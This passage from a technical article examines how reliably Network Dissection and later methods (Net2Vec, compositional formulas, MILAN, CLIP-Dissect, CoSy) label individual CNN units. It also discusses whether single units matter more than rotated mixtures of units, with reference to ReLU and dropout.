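With an overlap of 350 pixels, the unit passes and gets the label "lamp", though 93% of the area it marks is something else. Some of that area may be just outside the outline of a lamp, but the formula counts it the same as a response to an unrelated object. The overlap is still more than 17 times what chance would give. A unit that passes does favour lamps, but its activity isn't enough to conclude that a lamp is present. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors and found that they often missed the object or responded without it.

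Bau and colleagues say that a different threshold would change how many units count as detectors in every network, but not how the networks rank. The exact threshold therefore matters less for comparing networks than for deciding what any one unit detects.

The fixed allowance of 0.5% also limits which concepts a unit can match at all. Suppose a unit marks a share m of the pixels and a concept covers a larger share c. The best possible case is that every marked pixel lies on the concept. The overlap is then m and the union is c, so the IoU is m / c. To pass, the unit needs

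0.005 / c > 0.04, and therefore c < 0.125.

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot pass, however well the unit detects it. If walls covered 200,000 of the million pixels, a unit that marked 5,000 pixels, all of them wall, would have an IoU of only 0.025. A concept that covers fewer than 200 pixels cannot pass either, even if the unit marks all of them, because the unit's other marked pixels make the union too large.

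These limits are approximate, because the unit may not mark exactly 0.5% of the pixels that count towards a given score. According to *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short version of the 2017 paper, the cut-off comes from the whole dataset. But the IoU sums include only images that have at least one label from the concept's category. A photograph with no texture labels shouldn't count against a unit that detects stripes, because nobody has checked the photograph for stripes. If a texture unit marks 2% of the pixels in the images with texture labels, the upper limit for a texture rises from 12.5% to 50%.

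This leeway disappears for colours because every pixel in Broden has one of 11 colour names, so the scored images are the whole dataset and the 12.5% limit applies almost exactly. An average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, and a perfect detector for it would have an IoU of only 0.055. The most common colours probably cover more than 12.5%, in which case no unit could pass as a detector for them. Network Dissection is therefore likely to undercount colour units. In the MIT list for conv5, only one of the 99 units that pass is labelled with a colour, red.

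### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the method against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. Three people had already described each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most strongly. The researchers took the most common description, or, if all three differed, the one its writer was most confident about. New raters then judged whether that description was valid, and the unit counted as interpretable if they agreed that it was.

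For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, along with a word or short phrase. They answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the highlighted regions. The phrase was either the human description or the label from Network Dissection, and raters didn't know which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
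|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In conv5, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human ones. The 71% applies only to the 194 units that people could describe, so it corresponds to about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. The comparison favors the human labels, because a unit was tested only if an earlier group of raters had approved its human description.

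The gap between human and automatic labels is widest in conv1, where the method's labels did worst. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's vocabulary, which has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to. A person can write "horizontal lines" or "diagonal edge", but the method is limited to the nearest of 47 textures and 11 colours.

The longer paper breaks these results down by the type of concept people said each unit detects. For the 114 conv5 units that people said detect objects, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels and 90% of the human ones. For the 23 texture units, the figures were 39% and 96%. The method did better than people only for scenes, with 86% against 81%, but there were just 21 scene units.

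Some disagreements come from describing the same pattern in different words. People called one conv4 unit "horizontal lines", while the method chose "crosswalk", which is made of parallel stripes. People called another unit "windows", and the method chose "chequered". Rows of windows on an office block look like a chequerboard, so the images alone may not be enough to tell which label is right.

Because the raters saw only the 15 strongest images for each unit, their approval says little about whether a label suits its weaker responses.

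### From colours to objects

The descriptions people wrote for the interpretable units also differ by layer. The table gives the numbers Zhou and colleagues report in the longer paper.

| Type of description | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
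| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 interpretable units in conv1, but only 35 of the 194 in conv5. The number of units matched to objects and parts rises from 2 to 130. The 2014 study found the same shift using its own six groups, and the shift is consistent with the growth of the receptive field with depth.

Network Dissection's own labels show a similar pattern. In conv1 of an object-trained AlexNet, MIT CSAIL lists 13 of 96 units as detectors, covering seven concepts: four colours, two textures and "sky". In conv3 of a scene-trained AlexNet, it lists 101 of 384 units, covering 38 concepts. The scene-trained network's conv5 list is the most varied, with 99 detectors covering 61 concepts, even though conv3 has 50% more units.

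An object label doesn't always mean that a unit detects anything complex. The conv1 unit labelled "sky" takes its input from a patch 11 pixels wide, so it can only respond to a colour or a very simple pattern that is common in sky. Broden classes grass, trees and sky as objects, and these labels top the conv3 list, with at least nine units for grass alone. A unit can match any of them fairly well by responding to texture and colour. Labels such as "car", "bed" and "aeroplane", which appear in the conv5 list, are better evidence that a unit responds to an object's shape.

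In conv5, the method also finds relatively more textures than people do. It labels 51 of the 99 detectors in the MIT list as objects and 36 as textures, whereas people described nearly five times as many units as objects as they did as textures. The MIT list comes from a network that was trained for longer, so the two counts needn't agree exactly. But raters rejected most of the method's labels for texture units, and the method labelled the unit that people saw as "windows" as "chequered". Some of the 36 may well be object or part detectors that match a texture better than anything else in Broden.

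Bau and colleagues also followed conv5 during training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, when the network had processed roughly as many images as the training set contains. Units didn't change from texture or material detectors into object detectors, but some switched from one object to another. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that first matched roads and later cars. By the end of training it was the best car detector in the layer, with the IoU of 0.19 in the MIT list.

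## How reliable are the labels given to units?

A label such as "lamp" implies that the unit is active where an image contains a lamp and inactive elsewhere. This can be wrong, because the label is based on only a small part of the unit's behaviour. Critics object that labels ignore weaker activations, that it may take several units to represent a concept, that one word is often too simple to describe a unit, and that the label depends on which words and images a researcher uses.

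### Below the strongest activations

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) were early to raise the problem of weaker activations. They pointed out that even if the ten images that activate a unit most strongly all show cats, it is unclear how the unit responds to other cats. A real cat detector would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else.

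Gale and colleagues tested AlexNet against this standard in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then measured the selectivity of about 5,200 units in conv5 and the first two fully connected layers. The table shows four measures for one unit in a fully connected layer, which is most selective for the Monarch butterfly class.

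| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the 60 strongest images that belong to the class | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity | (mean activation for the class − mean for all other images) / (sum of the two means) | 0.92 |
| Recall at the same cut-off | share of the class's images that are among those 60 | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | share of the class above a cut-off − share of other images above it, at the best cut-off | 0.82 |

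This unit is a Monarch detector by the 2014 standard of Zhou and colleagues, which requires a precision above 0.75. Only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs are among the top 60 images, but even a perfect detector could have only 60 there. The spread of activations is better evidence against the label. The unit's activation for Monarchs ranges from zero, for 72 of them, to its maximum of 95, with a mean of 39. Another Monarch unit, in the next layer, separated butterflies from everything else better than any other unit in the network, but at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. A single mislabelled photograph could cause that, but the results were similarly poor when Gale and colleagues allowed 5% of the images above the cut-off to be wrong.

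They also report that, at the cut-off with the best informedness, more than 99% of the images that excite the first unit are not Monarchs. This is largely because Monarchs are rare, at about one in 580 images. A unit that exceeded its cut-off for 90% of Monarchs and only 8% of other images would also have an informedness of 0.82, yet about 98% of the images above the cut-off would not be Monarchs. Such a unit responds far more often to Monarchs than to other images, but its activity alone is poor evidence that an image shows one.

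Class selectivity can mislead in a different way, because it compares averages. A unit that is active for one image of a class and no others gets a perfect score of 1. In the second fully connected layer, two thirds of the units tested had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 of the 2,239 had a precision above 0.9. One unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", while the most common class among its strongest images was "orangutan".

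Gale and colleagues then looked at 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 networks. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which had a bus label. All 49 units were more active on average for buses than for other images. But none had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly, and nine had none, including the unit with the highest IoU for buses in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet.

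This comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, which matches regions within images instead of whole images. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a photograph of a bus behind a traffic light may count as a false alarm. Even so, a unit whose top 100 images include no buses shouldn't be called a "bus detector". The best units match their labels better. One unit in VGG-16 had 53 bus images in its top 100, where chance would give fewer than one, and its mean activation was ten times as high for buses as for other images.

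Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that this depends partly on how selective a unit must be to count as a detector, and that some units do respond to features more common in one class than in others. Labeling a unit "bus" therefore supports only the claim that it is more active for buses than for most things, which is weaker than the claim that it detects buses.

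### How many units does a concept need?

A label can also mislead by suggesting that one unit is enough to recognise an object. Agrawal and colleagues measured how many of AlexNet's conv5 units it takes to recognise each of 20 kinds of object in photographs from the PASCAL dataset. They cropped the objects using hand-drawn boxes and took each unit's highest activation in its map, which gave 256 numbers per object. They then trained a linear classifier on these numbers for each class, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks objects of its class above everything else.

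| Class | Units for 50% of the full score | Units for 90% of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues found that the median class needed 10 units to reach half of the full score and 40 to reach 90% of it. They found units that came close to detecting a class by themselves only for bicycles, people, cars and cats, and concluded that AlexNet has a few such units but that most of its code is distributed.

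The numbers are upper limits, because ranking units by weight may miss a smaller set that works just as well. Even if a classifier needs 40 units, each may still have a clear meaning. A classifier for horses could combine units for legs, manes and brown fur, each of which a person could name.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, asked the same question about Broden's concepts, including parts, materials and colours. They tested AlexNet on the 682 concepts that have outlined regions. For each concept they learned one weight w_k per unit, and marked a position p as part of the concept if

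Σ w_k · [A_k(p) > T_k] > 0

The bracket is 1 where unit k's activation exceeds the usual cut-off for its top 0.5% of activations, and 0 elsewhere. Using a single unit is the same as setting all the other weights to zero, so a well-trained combination should always do at least as well on the training images. Fong and Vedaldi therefore compared single units with combinations on held-out images.

The learned combination of units matched or beat the best single unit for 76% of concepts in conv5 and 92% in conv1, so even simple patterns such as colours benefit from several units. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few training images, where the learned weights overfitted. Combinations scored two to four times as high as single units in networks trained on labelled images, and five to six times as high in networks trained without human labels. The best performance required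 about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

The same unit could also match several concepts. One conv5 unit was among the best for sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to respond to the torso of a grazing animal. In many photographs of a concept, the best single unit for that concept marked nothing correctly, often because the unit's activation never reached the cut-off. Fong and Vedaldi recommend showing examples from every tenth of the range of scores, instead of only the most impressive ones.

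Their results also contain the best defence of labelling single units. For 82% of concepts in conv5, units with higher IoU scores tended to get larger weights in the learned combination. Labelling the highest-scoring unit "dog" therefore correctly identifies an important contributor to the layer's representation of dogs, although the unit carries only part of the information.

### When a formula fits better than a word

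Some units respond consistently to a pattern that no single word in Broden describes. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to labels built with AND, OR and NOT. One unit in their network got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The score is still the IoU between the unit's most active regions and the regions that satisfy the formula.

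There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every possible operator and further concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes.

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single words to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, since the longer formulas include all the shorter ones as options, so individual cases are more persuasive. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", which passed the threshold with an IoU of 0.05 but was wrong about what the unit responds to. The ten-concept formula for the same unit has an IoU of 0.17 and covers pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields.

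Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful units were of several kinds:

- 50 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as several kinds of tower.
- 28 responded to a visual pattern that the words don't name. The formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" fits a unit that seems to respond to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
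- 10 responded to a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue.

A person had to look at the images to see that cradles, buses and fire escapes share vertical rails. A formula can therefore have a higher IoU than a word without being easier to understand.

Beam search can also miss the best formula, because the best pair of concepts may include one that scored badly alone. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed the first search algorithm guaranteed to find it. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on the IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula if that bound is too low. They found that where concepts overlap, as "wheel" and "car" do, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were suboptimal.

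Formulas can also describe a unit's weaker activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) clustered each unit's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each range. This partly addresses the complaint that labels describe only the strongest activations, but it replaces a one-word label with several formulas.

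### The choice of words and images

The "bullring" and "vertical rails" units show how much a label depends on the vocabulary. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that missing words are only part of the problem, because networks may rely on features that people don't use at all, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters. A method limited to a list of human concepts will label such a unit with the closest one, and people who look at the unit's images tend to find something familiar in them.

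Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the unit must alter how the network handles that concept. Network Dissection tests only the first condition, and Freiesleben finds the evidence for it weak. Even the best examples have an IoU of about 0.3. In ResNet, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "aeroplane".

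The critique is weaker on low IoU and missing concepts. A low IoU is partly a result of coarse activation maps and the fixed cut-off, and a network would not be expected to have a unit for a concept its task did not require. The 37 aeroplane units are stronger evidence against the labels. They may respond to different views or parts of an aeroplane, or to the sky around it, and a shared label hides those differences. Testing the second condition requires experiments that remove units, which no labelling method includes.

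### Labels without a fixed list

Two methods from 2022 dropped the fixed list of outlined concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model called MILAN to write a phrase for each unit. They first showed people the 15 images that most excited a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. This gave 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, which they used to train a captioning model. For a new unit with image regions E, MILAN chooses the description d with the highest value of

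log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The first term is high if a person is likely to describe these regions with d. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people use for many units, which favours specific descriptions such as "splashes of water" over vague ones.

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues held out one network at a time and scored how similar the generated descriptions were in meaning to those people had written. Across four networks, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and the logical formulas 0.01 to 0.03. The formulas that raised the IoU were therefore the least like what people write. However, the comparison favours ordinary phrases over strings of ANDs and ORs, and the formulas also drew on a smaller vocabulary.

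MILAN can mislabel units even though its vocabulary is open. It labeled one conv5 unit in AlexNet "noodle dishes", while a person had described the unit as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". It labeled a unit that responded to sea life "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues themselves describe the labels as partial and possibly noisy.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided human descriptions altogether by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions that can score how well any text fits any image. Their method has three steps:

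1. Use CLIP to score a large set of images against every word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Record the unit's mean activation for each image.
3. Choose the word that fits the unit's most exciting images best, after correcting for words that fit most units.

This method requires no manual outlining, and it labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. In a check of 500 randomly chosen units, the labels were a good match for 65.5% of them.

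Output units provide a stricter test because their correct labels are known. When Oikarinen and Weng limited the possible labels to the 1,000 class names and used ImageNet images, CLIP-Dissect chose the right name for 95% of ResNet-50's output units. Accuracy fell to 70.5% with Broden's images and to 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of things. The network and the possible labels stayed the same, so the change of images alone caused the drop. With ImageNet images, labels were also closer in meaning to the true class names when they were chosen from 20,000 common words rather than 3,000.

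Both methods fix the problem of the short list but still label a unit by its strongest activations. MILAN uses the top 15 images. CLIP-Dissect could use every image, but in practice it gives almost equal weight to the top 100 and none to the rest. It also ignores where in the image a unit is active, which makes it harder to label units for simple local patterns. It works only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well. Oikarinen and Weng add that no short phrase will describe a unit that does different things at different levels of activation.

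### Testing the labels

Most hidden units have no known correct label, so researchers most often check a label by showing people the images that activate the unit most strongly and asking whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates what this check misses with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a unit is active only for the first three, the right label is "pet".

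| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People who see only the images that activate a unit can measure what share of those images fit a label. For a unit that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet" on this measure. A researcher who collects pictures of a concept and checks whether the unit responds is measuring what share of those pictures activate it, and on this measure "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". IoU penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow.

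Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for any scoring method. They took a correct concept and made it too narrow, by deleting half of its labels at random, or too broad, by adding labels where the concept was absent. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they tested, drawn largely from 19 earlier studies, passed. IoU was among the five, which supports Network Dissection's choice of score, though they regard passing as a minimum requirement. Even a sound score can't select the right word if it is missing from the list.

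Another approach is to test a label on new images. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used a text-to-image generator to make pictures from each label, then compared the unit's activations for these pictures with those for ordinary photographs. One of their scores is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph. For ResNet-18's output units, this score averaged 0.98 with the true class names and 0.47 with random ones, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They also found that label quality varied widely between labelling methods and that labels were generally less accurate in lower layers.

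This test can detect a wrong label, but it is poor at detecting one that is too narrow. If a unit that responds to pets were labeled "dog", pictures of dogs would excite it about as reliably as pictures of various pets. The scores Kopf and colleagues used are among those that failed the 2025 tests.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, also used new images. They trained an InceptionV3 network to recognise ten kinds of scene from SUN2012, a large collection of scene photographs, and studied the 64 units of a fully connected layer. For each unit, they collected the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. A program then searched a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts for the description that best separated the two groups. This method, called concept induction,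 uses images that barely activate the unit, which MILAN and CLIP-Dissect do not.

Sen Sarma and colleagues checked each label by searching for it on Google Images, and confirmed it if at least 80% of the pictures they tested activated the unit. Of the 64 units, 32 passed, and 29 of those also responded significantly more strongly to a separate batch of pictures for their own label than to pictures for other labels. An earlier study with the same method had confirmed 19 units in a network trained on a different set of scenes.

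Half of the units therefore had no confirmed label, even in a small layer of a network with only ten classes to learn. Confirmed labels also varied in how informative they were. For 18 of the 32 units, more than half of the pictures for other labels also activated the unit. The "fence" unit responded to 99% of fence pictures but also to 78% of the others, so its activity is weak evidence of a fence. The "crosswalk" unit responded to 81% of crosswalk pictures and only 23% of the others, so its label is far more useful for predicting when it will activate.

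## Are single units special, or would any mixture of them do as well?

People who label single units assume that units are the right thing to label, but they could also label mixtures of units. A mixture is a weighted sum of the units' activations, with one weight per unit. Computing this sum at every position gives an activation map, which a person or Network Dissection can label just like a single unit's. A single unit is the mixture in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Researchers call a set of weights a direction because they picture the layer as a space with one axis per unit.

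Fong and Vedaldi found mixtures of units that matched concepts better than any single unit did, but they trained the mixing weights for that purpose. Random mixtures could be a bigger problem for labelling units. If they are as easy to name as single units, a list of nameable units is an arbitrary selection from countless equally good directions.

### Random mixtures that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that random mixtures of units are just as meaningful as single units. In networks trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, they collected the held-out images that most activated each unit they examined. They then did the same for randomly weighted sums of units. In both cases, the images in each set seemed to share a theme, and they concluded that there is "no distinction between individual high level units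 and random linear combinations".

They judged this by eye, without a score or a count of how many directions had a theme. The top few images can easily look alike even if the direction means very little. Similar photographs produce similar values across the whole layer, so if one photograph of a white flower happens to score very highly on a random mixture, others like it probably will too. The theme may disappear further down the ranking.

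### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to test whether single units are special. If most directions match nameable concepts, replacing every unit with a random mixture of units should leave the number of unique detectors about the same. If such directions are rare and training aligns them with the units, the number should fall.

They took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes and drew a random orthogonal matrix Q, with 256 rows and 256 columns. The mixtures are

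r = Q f(x)

where f(x) is the list of unit activations at one position for image x, and each row of Q holds the weights of one mixture. "Orthogonal" means that every row has length 1 and lies at right angles to every other row, so no mixture duplicates another. Multiplying by Q amounts to rotating the axes of the space. The squared weights in a row add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, and roughly half are negative. Each mixture therefore depends a little on almost every unit.

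The mixtures had 80% fewer unique detectors than the single units. In a layer whose units match 61 concepts, as in the MIT list, that would leave about 12. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations of the axes, and larger rotations left fewer unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both, but it fell more in the scene-trained network, which had more nameable units to begin with.

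Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for each concept with the best random mixture. For most concepts, the unit had a higher IoU and more consistent top patches. Heads were an exception, because the best mixture's top patches looked highly consistent even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. This may explain the 2013 result, since Szegedy and colleagues looked at only the most extreme images, while IoU uses the top 0.5% of conv5 positions, or about 50,000 across Broden's at least 59,000 images.

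The rotation test is good evidence that AlexNet's units are easier to name than random mixtures, but not that they are the best directions available. According to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, people found AlexNet's most important principal components (the directions along which its activations vary most) easier to interpret than its most important units.

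### Why a rotation loses no information

An example with two units shows why a rotation need not affect accuracy. Suppose one unit detects lamps and the other detects wheels, and a linear classifier computes a score for "bedroom" as 2 × lamp − 1 × wheel. Now replace the units with two mixtures:

A = 0.6 × lamp + 0.8 × wheel

B = −0.8 × lamp + 0.6 × wheel

The classifier's weights need the same rotation. The new weight for A is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, and the new weight for B is −0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = −2.2.

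| Photograph | Lamp, wheel | A, B | Score from units | Score from mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with a lamp | 5, 0 | 3, −4 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 1.2 + 8.8 = 10 |
| Street with a car | 0, 5 | 4, 3 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 1.6 − 6.6 = −5 |
| Room with a lamp and a bicycle | 5, 5 | 7, −1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 2.8 + 2.2 = 5 |

All three scores stay the same, but the mixtures are harder to name. Mixture A is active for both lamps and wheels, so it looks like a unit that responds to two unrelated things.

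This works for any number of units. Let Qᵀ be the transpose of Q, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. For an orthogonal matrix, QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which leaves every list of numbers unchanged. If w is the list of classifier weights, then

(Qw) · (Qf) = wᵀQᵀQf = w · f

The rest of the network doesn't have to be linear. If g stands for everything that happens after the layer, define a new second half as g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). Then

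g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The new second half of the network rotates the mixtures back into the original activations and then applies the original layers, so its prediction for each image is the same as the original network's.

Linear probing, the usual test of how well a representation transfers to other tasks, cannot detect a rotation either, because every linear classifier on the original units has a counterpart on the mixtures that gives identical scores. The two classifiers' weights also have the same overall size, so the common penalty on large weights is the same for both.

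### The rotation must be undone before the next nonlinear step

The proof requires applying Qᵀ to the mixtures before any other operation. Most convolutional networks of this kind use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In the example, the photograph of a bedroom gives A = 3 and B = −4. Applying ReLU first would change B to 0, and rotating back would then give 1.8 for lamp and 2.4 for wheel instead of 5 and 0, making the evidence for a wheel slightly stronger than the evidence for a lamp.

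Max-pooling causes a similar problem. Suppose one position contains only the lamp and its neighbour only the wheel. Pooling the original units keeps the larger value of each, giving 5 for lamp and 5 for wheel. Pooling the mixtures gives A = 4 and B = 3, which rotate back to 5 for wheel but 0 for lamp.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that an invertible linear change before ReLU has an equivalent after it only if it reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. For example, tripling a value and then setting negatives to zero gives the same result as setting negatives to zero and then tripling, but mixing two units before ReLU has no such equivalent after it.

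The experiments support this. Zhou and colleagues rotated the output of AlexNet's last pooling step, which feeds directly into a fully connected layer. That layer begins with weighted sums, so its weights can compensate for the rotation. They retrained the fully connected layers from scratch in both cases and reached 51.7% accuracy on scenes with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal instead rotated the values just before ReLU in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023). They used a small convolutional network that had reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They rotated one layer, froze it, retrained all the later layers, then moved on to the next. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when they froze layers with random, untrained weights, and the increase was larger for deeper layers.

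### Can a network be accurate without nameable units?

Bau and colleagues conclude from the rotation that high discriminative power, meaning that a representation separates the classes well, neither guarantees interpretable units nor depends on them. They are right if "representation" means the list of values that a classifier reads. The rotated list separates the classes exactly as well with a fifth as many unique detectors, so most of the nameable units are not needed for that separation.

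The rotation experiment is a weaker argument about whole networks. The rotated network still computes the original conv5 units, because it needs their activations to form the mixtures, and the next step recovers those activations or does something equivalent. The experiment therefore produces an accurate network that still has nameable units, with an extra layer in which they are hard to see. Ordinary training of AlexNet could not make conv5 output the rotated values, because many of them are negative and ReLU never outputs a negative number.

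The argument also leaves open whether interpretability and accuracy rise together across trained networks. A researcher can rotate a trained network's representation and make it less interpretable without reducing its accuracy, but the kinds of training that give high accuracy may still tend to produce interpretable units. Testing this requires comparing trained networks without rotating them.

In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues add that interpretability is not an obstacle to discriminative power. Rotation partly supports this, because anyone given the mixtures could rotate them back and recover the nameable units without losing discriminative power. But that works only because the original representation had nameable units. Other accurate representations may have no rotation that makes their units easy to name, and adding pressure towards nameable units during training may reduce accuracy.

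### Why training might favour single units

The training objective does not explicitly involve single units, so the drop in unique detectors needs another explanation. The most likely one is ReLU. Brown and colleagues consider a two-layer network without ReLU. The second layer could undo any rotation of the first, so the network could make the same predictions with any set of axes, and training would not favor aligning concepts with the units.

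ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from all other directions. Suppose a layer picks up weak, unreliable signs of lamps in many images. A unit devoted to lamps can have a negative bias that keeps it at zero until the signs are strong. If the same signs are spread over two mixtures that also respond to wheels, no cut-off on either mixture can remove the weak signs of lamps without also affecting the response to wheels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a layer like this as having a privileged basis, meaning that its design encourages features to line up with the units, though it does not guarantee that they will.

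Godfrey and colleagues tested this explanation on ResNet-50, which is built from blocks that add their input to their output and then apply ReLU. In the standard network, rotating a block's output reduced the number of units that Network Dissection could match to a concept, as in AlexNet. When they trained a version without the ReLU at that point, rotation no longer reduced the number. In ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that also has no activation function there, rotation increased it. Even before rotation, both networks had far fewer units that matched a concept at that point than the standard ResNet-50. This would be expected if the units were no more special than any other direction, but it also left fewer matches for rotation to remove.

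Language models also have layers that apply such a function to each unit separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computation in those layers can be described as sparsely with single units as with features that a second model learns from the activations.

If ReLU makes the unit axes special, networks that start from different random weights might end up with similar units, and to some extent they do. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the units of separately trained ResNet-20 networks match each other better than random mixtures do, and that the match weakens gradually as the units are rotated further from their original axes. Godfrey and colleagues used a connecting layer to join the early layers of one small network to the later layers of another. When that layer could only reorder and rescale units,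 accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the places they tried. When it could form any linear mixture, accuracy hardly fell. Many units therefore have a rough counterpart in the other network, but some of the information is divided differently among the units.

Brown and colleagues found even less agreement. Except in the narrowest networks, the units of two trained networks matched each other less well than those of two untrained ones. Rotating a layer before ReLU also ruined accuracy, so some sets of axes must be much better than others, but a network can evidently do well with any of several.

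Dropout is another possible reason. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step (*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, 2013), so it also treats the unit axes differently from other directions. Dropout is commonly thought to stop units from relying on particular partners, which might push each unit to detect something useful by itself, but Helmbold and Long found simple cases that count against this view (*Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, 2016). When the correct output was the sum of the inputs, training with dropout could still produce negative weights.

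The lamp example also shows that dropout could discourage nameable units. If dropout switches off the lamp unit, the bedroom photograph's score falls from 10 to 0. With the mixtures, the score falls to 8.8 if A is dropped and to 1.2 if B is dropped, so spreading the evidence gives some protection against losing all of it.

When Zhou and colleagues trained a scene-recognition AlexNet without dropout, conv5 had fewer object detectors but more texture detectors. Dropout may therefore encourage object detectors, but AlexNet uses it only in the fully connected layers, so dropout never switches off conv5 units and can affect them only indirectly. Zhou and colleagues also found fewer detectors with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. They liken it to a random rotation.

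## Why do some units respond to unrelated things?

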